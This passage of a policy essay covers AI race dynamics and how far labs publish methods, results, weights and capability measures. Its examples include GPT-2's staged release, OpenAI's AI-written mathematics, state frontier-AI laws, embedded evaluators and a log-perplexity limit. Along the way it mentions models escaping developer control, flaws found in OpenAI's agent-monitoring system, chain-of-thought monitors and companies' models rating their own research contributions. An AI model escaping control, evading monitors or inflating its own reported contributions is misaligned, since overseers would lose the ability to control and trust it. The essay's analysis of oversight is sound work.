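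While the Americans hurried because they could not see their rival's progress, the Soviets had a much clearer view of the Americans and hurried because of what they saw. Holloway finds that the reports from Fuchs, Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made the Soviet effort more urgent. This fits the prediction of race models that seeing a close or leading rival can make competitors hurry when no agreement restrains them.

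### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American and Soviet governments built their bombs for their own use, whereas AI companies have to sell what they build. New products regularly show rivals the minimum a company can do, so an overestimate of its released models should not last the four years that the missile gap did. Rivals learn much less from these products about unreleased models. AI also changes so quickly that an error lasting six months could matter as much as one lasting several years did with missiles.

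AI researchers are also much freer to leave. Pasechnik had to flee his country to reveal what he knew, while an AI researcher can take a job with a competitor. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* stresses that good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth trying, and that spies can't easily steal this because nobody has written it down. A company can get it legally by hiring those researchers. A secret lead in methods should therefore be harder to keep in AI than it was in nuclear physics.

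The largest difference is that a model can be copied. Even with the plutonium bomb design their spies took from the Manhattan Project, the Soviets needed uranium mines, reactors, and four years of forced labour and heavy spending to build a bomb. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters needs only enough chips to run it, so theft could close a gap in days rather than years. The thief would still have to learn how to build the next model, or steal that one too. Hatz notes that releasing trained parameters has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

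## Deciding which research to publish

A company can publish how it trained a model without releasing the trained parameters, or publish the model's test scores without revealing its methods. Rivals learn different things from each, so which parts of AI research are open matters more than whether it is open overall.

### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. It judges openness by two standards. The first favours people alive today, who gain if the benefits of AI arrive sooner. The second counts future generations equally, which makes avoiding a catastrophe that ruins humanity's future far more important than getting the benefits early.

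Publishing source code and scientific findings looks good by the first standard, because it spreads useful techniques and probably speeds up progress. Bostrom was less sure about a rule forcing every company to publish. Researchers would waste less effort repeating each other's work, but companies that couldn't profit from their own ideas might spend less on research.

He thought that publishing code and science could do harm by the second standard, because it shrinks the leader's lead. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the frontier. Suppose a leader needs six months to build and test safety controls once the rest of its system works. It can do this and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but a competitor will pass it if its lead is only three months. Having more competitors makes it more likely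 that one of them will skip the controls. A close race also discourages controls that make a system slower or less capable. In Armstrong's model of bitter rivals, publishing a method is as dangerous as having it stolen, because both reduce the lead.

Whether small laboratories can keep up depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favours the companies and governments that can buy it. If ideas are scarce, openness can favour small groups, which can start from everyone else's discoveries. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The probability that n researchers working together find all of them within y years is

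(1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

Suppose each researcher has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding each missing idea (r = 0.01), and a laboratory needs to find five ideas in five years. If everyone works in secret, a laboratory with 100 researchers has a 97 per cent chance of finding all five, and one with ten researchers has a chance of less than 1 per cent. If other people publish four of the ideas, the small laboratory's chance rises to 39 per cent and the large one's to 99 per cent. The large laboratory is then about two and a half times as likely to succeed as the small one, instead of about a hundred times. But the model leaves out computing power, which a laboratory does not gain by learning published ideas.

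Bostrom thought sharing data was much like sharing science and code, except that sharing data can violate people's privacy and many data sets are useful for only one application.

He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good by both standards. A team can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about what the system can do, so outside critics should help safety research more than capability research. A project that is open about its goals and how it is run may also persuade competitors that they would benefit if it won, which would give them less reason to cut corners.

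He supported publishing safety techniques only if they did not reveal too much else. That condition is hard to meet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell.

Bostrom left open whether developers should reveal their capabilities. Revealing them helps society prepare and shows a government when it might need to step in, but he cited Armstrong's finding that it can also make a race more dangerous. He was also undecided about when developers should be open about their science. Findings published decades before advanced AI would have spread by then anyway, so a project could publish openly at first and stop later. But nobody could then rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits.

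In *Clopen AI*, an article on a draft of Bostrom's analysis, Krakovna (2016) argued for deciding separately whether to publish each kind of technical information. She considered papers less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She also suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective, but not the code that makes the system good at achieving it. This would suit a system with a clearly written objective. Language models learn much of their behaviour from examples, so the equivalent today would be to publish the rules and examples a company uses to train them, which would also help its rivals.

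### From open papers to closed reports

Open publication was normal for much of the 2010s. Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Companies benefited from allowing this because talented researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, put openness in its name. In its April 2018 charter, however, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

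MIRI went further that November and announced that it would keep its research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. It feared that work meant to make AI safer might also help others build more powerful systems. It also wanted its researchers to think without worrying whether each idea was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed, though outsiders could hardly judge the work for themselves. It has since turned mainly to public argument and policy.

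In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released larger versions and looked for misuse. It saw no strong evidence of any, and released the full model in November.

The delay gave less protection than it seemed to, because OpenAI had published GPT-2's method and test results in February. By August two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released a copy of similar size, using computing power worth about $50,000. Withholding the parameters would have worked better if training had been expensive or the method secret. GPT-2 also became famous partly because OpenAI had called it too risky to release, which fits Bostrom's remark that secrecy sometimes attracts attention.

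Companies still use staged release in late 2026, but now more to control access than to prepare for full publication. Anthropic let selected customers try Claude Mythos before it released a model of the same class to the public, but it has not published the parameters of either. OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test results but no information about the model's size, design, data, hardware or training compute. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much before. OpenAI had disclosed both results and methods for GPT-2, but publishing results without the methods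 has since become normal for the leading American companies.

Google kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind on every method needs about three times as much compute to get the same result. The embargo covers only some papers from one company, so its real effect must be smaller. Needing three times as much compute could decide a contest between two close rivals, but it hardly matters to a small laboratory with one five-hundredth of the leaders' compute.

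Leading Chinese laboratories were more open. DeepSeek, whose success surprised officials who had not read its papers, published both its methods and its models' weights, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI also released strong open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talent. American companies had published for much the same reason ten years earlier. Publishing also suits a company that is behind, because it has less of a lead to lose. Chinese companies were still releasing strong open-weight models in 2026, but a company that took the lead would have more reason to stop.

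### Whether a finding helps attackers or defenders

The fears about GPT-2 concerned criminals rather than rival laboratories. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing a finding helps people who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. AI researchers had borrowed their answer to this question from computer security, where revealing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can fix it and send the fix to every user.

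Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume that publication will help defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it themselves or could not use it. It helps defenders more if they are willing to work on a solution, a solution exists, and they can spread it quickly. Developers can usually fix a flaw in a web browser and send the fix to users quickly, but a method for generating convincing scams exploits human trust, which a software update cannot fix.

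Research on general capabilities is harder still to classify. Unlike a software flaw, a method that makes training ten times cheaper can't be repaired. It gives attackers better models for finding weaknesses in software and defenders better models for repairing them. Attackers may gain more at first, because they need only one weakness while defenders have to install every repair.

When a repair is slow, the order in which people learn of a discovery matters a lot. AI companies told the American government about discoveries affecting cryptographic systems before the public announcement of December 2026. This gave the operators of sensitive networks a head start, but a foreign government could reasonably worry that it gave American spies one too.

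What attackers already know also depends on who they are. A rival laboratory might be a month from the same discovery, and a foreign intelligence service might already have stolen it. Those two would learn little from publication, but a criminal group may learn something it would never have found itself. A company therefore has a better case for secrecy if it worries mainly about misuse than if it worries mainly about a capable foreign state.

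### The argument over training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that companies should not train AGI in secret. If they did, a few people inside one company would have to judge whether the system was safe, without criticism from most of the scientists able to find their mistakes. They could also gain enormous power before voters or legislators knew the system existed. He wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements, let employees describe how they used internal models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models.

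Kokotajlo once believed that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He came to think that they would race almost as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Critics replied that announcing progress and giving outside researchers access to an internal model would reveal a lot about which research directions worked. Rivals could copy those directions, use the announcements to raise money, and train their own models on the internal model's answers. Outside researchers might also misuse a model without its usual safeguards. Supporters answered that companies could monitor 10,000 researchers closely and limit how much each could use the model. They also thought that investors and people in the industry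 already knew roughly what was happening, so secrecy mostly kept everyone else from taking it seriously.

A company that discloses its research alone gives away its lead, possibly to a less careful rival. If every company has to disclose, careful companies also learn from careless ones. One critic still worried that the companies that spend the most on guarding secrets may also spend the most on safety, so even a rule that applied to every company could hurt them more.

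The AI Futures Project has since gone further in Plan A, its proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of regulation. Everyone could see whatever an AI researcher at a company could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. Only the models' weights, customers' data and a few other sensitive items would stay protected.

A member of METR's staff defended this "total research transparency" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. While preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. When the group could consult more people, they raised considerations it had missed. In another exercise, a single employee tested a company's systems for three weeks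 and had to keep the results from his manager.

This is good evidence that narrow, confidential access leads to worse safety research. But METR's problems also suggest less drastic remedies, such as letting evaluators ask open questions and talk to more colleagues. The blog post concedes that full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects the world to settle for less transparency.

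Plan A would pair transparency with an agreement to regulate frontier AI together. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side could respond if the other broke the truce. Without that agreement, the same disclosures would narrow the gap between rivals but leave them with no commitments to enforce. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal is riskier in this respect because it asks companies to become more transparent while the race continues.

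### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI showed what an unreleased model could do but said little about how it worked. In May it shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and during the summer it published the results described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians regard as among the most important in their field. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model that had begun training only on 28 August had solved more than 100 other open problems. The company did not list the problems and acknowledged that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

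AGMAI, a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI, collected more than 600 replies from other mathematicians before publishing *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. AGMAI says companies that do so anyway should release significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost. They should also disclose how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

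On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name.

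Knowing that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems makes the release much more informative. If each of the 372 families answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of the problems. If OpenAI had tried 400,000, the same number of successes would point to a much weaker model. But OpenAI chose both the problems and the results worth publishing, so the percentage is weak evidence of how the model would do on other problems. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the model improved between the September announcement and the October release, because OpenAI may have tried more problems in that time.

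Checking the claims was slow. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI had translated only about 300 of the results into a form that a computer could verify, and that it soon had to correct or retract some papers. Computer verification also has limits. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code verifying the Navier–Stokes solution did not match the published paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code probably contained a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's.

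On 26 October OpenAI announced further results and tried three ways of releasing them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published the mathematics for anyone to explain, and published the computer science but asked a group of experts to write explanations. It gave the physics to five outside physicists, who would decide when to release it. The physics included a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis.

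Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in a blog post titled *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. He quotes OpenAI's statement that its models had produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, almost seven weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had waited for computer verification, which finished on 16 October. AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately.

According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November and published the verification code, but withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* recounts that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code. Withholding part of a result may therefore protect less than it once did, though rebuilding an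 explanation from a complete proof is much easier than rebuilding a training method from a test score.

The physicists released the written proof later in November. They said they had delayed it to check an extraordinary claim, but Woit points out in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already made the claim public, so the delay only prevented others from challenging it. He considers the announcement seriously misleading because OpenAI claimed a "completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics, yet he found that the material lacked the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. But Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". A foreign government that read only the announcement could not have known whether to believe Woit or Witten.

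Many mathematicians objected to more than the delays. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* describes AGMAI's fear of a two-tier system in which companies with private models advance faster than everyone else. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that researchers might talk less about unfinished work, in case it helped a company's model. If so, OpenAI's disclosures would make mathematics more secretive.

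These are good reasons for mathematicians to dislike the practice. But stopping it would deprive anyone trying to estimate the hidden lead of one of the few public tests of unreleased models. Publishing results with the details AGMAI wants would serve both groups better than publishing nothing or issuing a press release.

The episode also bears on Kokotajlo's belief that announcements don't make rivals race harder. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its best model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing power, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Learning what a rival could do, without learning how, was enough to redirect OpenAI's effort. OpenAI's research as a whole may not have sped up, since the chips might otherwise have been used for different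 experiments. OpenAI also acted before Anthropic had published the news, so keeping quiet would not necessarily have prevented the reaction.

### What a leader and a small laboratory should publish

When a leading laboratory publishes a method, the main drawback is that its lead shrinks, which leaves less time for safety work. A small laboratory that kept secret an advance as large as the Transformer would still be behind leaders with 500 times its compute. If it published the method, those leaders could apply the same gain to all their chips, sharply advancing the frontier. Publication removes the danger that a small laboratory will take a surprise lead, but it may speed up the whole race.

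A small laboratory should therefore be more willing to reveal how capable its systems are than how it built them, especially since outsiders have little other evidence about it. If a public announcement would attract imitators or attackers, the laboratory could tell a government confidentially, for instance through a mandatory report.

The table assumes that no agreement yet restrains the race. If an agreement let rivals respond to cheating, the case for publishing levels would be much stronger, and even sharing some methods might be safe.

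| What to publish | Effect on rivals' speed | Effect on outsiders' knowledge | Leader | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Large if it saves a lot of compute, above all for rivals with many chips | They learn how the developer works, but not how good its best model is | Withhold major advances until rivals have them | Withhold a major advance that leaders could scale up; publish minor ones |
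| Level | Little technical help, but may prompt rivals to try harder or in a new direction | Large gain if others can check the result and know how many attempts failed | Publish if the lead is large or rivals already know; if a hostile rival is close, tell a limited audience | Disclose, at least to a government, because few other signs exist |
| Safety technique | Usually small, but larger if it also improves the product | They can judge and improve the developer's precautions | Publish by default, since a rival's accident could harm everyone | Publish by default, and ask larger developers to test it on stronger models |
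| Weights | Immediate help to anyone with enough chips to run the model, and impossible to reverse | They can test that model thoroughly, but learn little about unreleased ones | Withhold frontier models; release older ones if equally capable open models exist | Release if it adds little to existing open models; withhold specialised models that could help make weapons |

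## Reporting the level of progress without revealing the methods

If developers reported how capable their AI systems are but not how they built them, governments would be less uncertain about how far ahead a secretive lab is, and rivals would learn little they could copy. But a report is useful only if outsiders believe it, and the best evidence for it is the model and its training records, which the developer most wants to protect.

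Developers report their progress in four main ways. The law requires some developers to report to regulators, and some let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI has proposed a measure that every developer could publish. OpenAI and Anthropic also estimate the share of their research that AI already does.

### Reports to regulators

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the three laws share the same compute and revenue thresholds. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under the same control.

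Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An example of catastrophic risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The summaries are confidential. The public gets a report on a model only when the developer makes that model available to others, and the developer can black out trade secrets.

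New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds and similar summaries. Large frontier developers must also register with a state office, which publishes a list of them. The office may share the summaries with other parts of government, whereas California's law explicitly allows this only for reports of serious incidents and reports from employees. This difference matters for strategic stability because the federal government, unlike a state office, might be able to reassure Beijing about what American companies have built.

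Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor gets all the materials it needs but must keep them confidential (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois also requires regular summaries on internal models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, so a company could pass with an internal model far better than anything outsiders know about.

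The penalties are small relative to a large lab's spending. In New York and Illinois they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Anthropic spent $3 million on computing and infrastructure about every hour and a half in the first half of 2026.

### Which laboratories the laws miss

The fifty-person laboratory's 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the compute threshold. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million and take 1,000 chips almost eight years. A specialised biological model also falls outside the laws, whatever its size, because they cover only models trained on broad data for general use.

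The revenue threshold also exempts well-funded labs with nothing to sell from some reporting. Safe Superintelligence is one such lab, and with $1 billion for computing it could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to submit summaries on its internal models or publish a report until it released a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally used computing power to decide which developers were large, and switched to revenue to match California. The original test might have covered a company with many chips and no customers. The revenue test would still cover a secret team inside Google, because Google's revenue counts.

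California's legislators recognized part of the problem in SB 53, which states that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover. The compute threshold will need review soon. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 next year, and a developer could reach it without reporting anything.

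The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in less than ten months. But *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) describes it as an open question whether the Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but exempts those built solely for scientific research and development.

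### What the reports leave out

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think this exemption should not cover companies that use AI to speed up commercial research. But they find that European regulators would still learn little about a purely internal model. The regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because detailed reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market.

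The American laws have other gaps. California and New York require developers to explain how they review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines "extensively". Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are important enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting.

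The summaries come every three months, but if time horizons double every four months, an internal model's horizon can grow by a factor of 1.7 between summaries. The regulator receives no test data and, under California and New York law, cannot independently check what the company has written. New York's register lists the companies the regulator could ask, but not their models.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specific contents for these reports. Developers would publish their internal models' scores on tests of AI research and programming after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They would disclose how the models differ from public ones and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them. Regulators would also learn how long the models work without human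 direction and how many of their changes to training systems are reviewed by a person.

Some of these details would help rivals. Charnock and colleagues recognise that if a company is known to have moved much of its computing to internal models, competitors could do the same. They therefore propose that companies publish only broad summaries, delay some information, and give sensitive figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. This division is sensible, and a regulator would learn far more about the hidden lead from the scores than from a risk summary. But the best models already score close to the maximum on the proposed tests, and a developer could still choose which internal model to test.

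### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of finding out whether it has reported on its best model. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month both companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encouraged companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator but left open who would pay and how much access evaluators would get.

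Anthropic acted first when, in October, it gave six METR researchers office space, company laptops and about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR can therefore report how capable a model is without revealing its design.

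OpenAI had already tried a more restricted arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore can't tell whether any redactions protected trade secrets or hid embarrassing results.

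Commercial ties and small teams also limit what evaluators can do. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably still discover that a company had a much better model than it admitted, because hundreds of employees would be using it, but they are less likely to notice a small project in another building.

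Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. At the time, the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has good reason to protect its methods, since an evaluator who knows them could later work for a rival. But employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

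### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of the company's progress that reveals almost nothing about its methods. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's underlying intelligence, which later training and prompting bring out. A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its log-perplexity is its average error in making these predictions:

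Log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score 0. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of their training. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means):

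| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning productively |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking solutions to open mathematical problems |
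| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot yet name |

Pachocki worries most about AI improving pretraining. He thinks deep learning could see a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as early as 2027, and doubts that research on controlling AI would keep up. His figures already fell much faster in 2026. He attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

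He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, and stop at those limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. One condition for going further might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them. But as PYMNTS points out, he doesn't propose a first limit or a date.

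### How well perplexity measures progress

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of log-perplexity. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity does not measure any task people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, especially in reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable even for an ideal model.

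Progress is hard to judge because the minimum is unknown. Suppose it is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 then removes about a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of it. If the minimum were 0.40, the second fall would remove only a quarter. A limit at 0.70 could therefore be much closer to the best possible model than it looks, or much further from it.

The figures leave out gains made after pretraining, which is a more serious problem for anyone using them to estimate a hidden lead. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Neither log-perplexity nor pretraining compute captured the gains from reasoning training in that time. A developer could also stay within the proposed limit while making its model much more capable through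 later training.

Since then pretraining has improved again, with a large drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further drop to OpenAI's next internal model. The last figure lets outsiders compare a model they can't use with its predecessors on the same scale, which they can rarely do. They can't infer from it how much better the internal model will be at any particular task.

Part of the apparent progress may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because the test sample is small. He also points out that abilities and log-perplexity have improved together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Google DeepMind researchers cited by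 PYMNTS say that a model with low perplexity is not necessarily accurate.

Different tokenizers can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while model B splits it into 300 tokens and scores 0.70. A predicts the text better, since its total error is 250 × 0.80 = 200 and B's is 300 × 0.70 = 210, yet B has the lower log-perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggests comparing the error per byte instead, which removes this problem but still requires a common test text.

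Microsoft is the first company besides OpenAI known to have published a comparable figure. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison is unusually good because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use the test, which other companies don't have. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that when the proposal appeared, neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report described any other developer as agreeing to the limits.

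Anthropic had published no figures when Mowshowitz wrote. Because of its recent share sale, securities rules restrict what it can announce until 14 December. It might also face lawsuits for leaving such an important number out of its prospectus. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contains equivalent scores, but he has no inside information.

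A common test would also have to stay secret, because a developer could improve its score by training on the test text. OpenAI's test is secret, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of the results. If an outside evaluator kept a new text secret and tested every company's models on it, the scores would be easier to compare and to believe.

### Companies that grade their own automation

Companies also report how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A rival worried that a company's research is about to speed up would find these figures more relevant than log-perplexity. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind them.

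A small bias could change the result a lot. If the models wrongly credited Claude with 10 per cent of the work that people had led, a true share of 18 per cent would appear as 26 per cent. The low figure for February suggests that the ratings were not that generous then, but the error could change with a different rater or different kinds of work. Anthropic's staff had already overestimated Mythos's research contributions. OpenAI has a similar problem. Kwon and Casper quote Altman's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had one, based on its own measurements.

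Even an accurate measure of automation may be a poor guide to the speed of research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview gave its staff an average fourfold gain in productivity, but the monitoring group cited by AP found that the speed of Anthropic's development had only about doubled over a year. The two figures cover different periods, but time spent waiting for experiments probably explains part of the difference. The outside group's estimate of speed is more useful for strategic stability than the company's estimate of how much work it has automated.

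| Instrument | What it reveals | Who sees it, and when | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reports | The developer's view of the risks from internal models | State regulators, usually every three months; the public only on release | Nobody in California or New York; in Illinois, an auditor of compliance from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the level, pace and safety of internal models | Evaluators during development; the public later, with redactions | The evaluators, within the access the company allows |
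| Log-perplexity | Progress in pretraining | Everyone, when the developer chooses | Nobody outside the company so far |
| Automation indices | How much research AI does | Everyone, when the developer chooses | Mostly the company and its own models |

### Which rivals a report would calm

In the race models without a truce, a rival that learns it is far behind often takes fewer risks, while one that learns it is close has more reason to take them. OpenAI's figures could have both effects. They may persuade a distant competitor that it can't catch up by skipping safety tests, but they also show Microsoft that its base model is about level with the one behind a recent OpenAI model. Microsoft welcomed the disclosure as a step towards coordination, so it may not react by racing, but a more hostile competitor with the same score might.

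The same figures would be much more useful if developers had agreed on limits, because each could see whether the others were complying. But OpenAI published its figures before anyone had agreed to a limit, so for now they can't serve that purpose and might spur its rivals to move faster.

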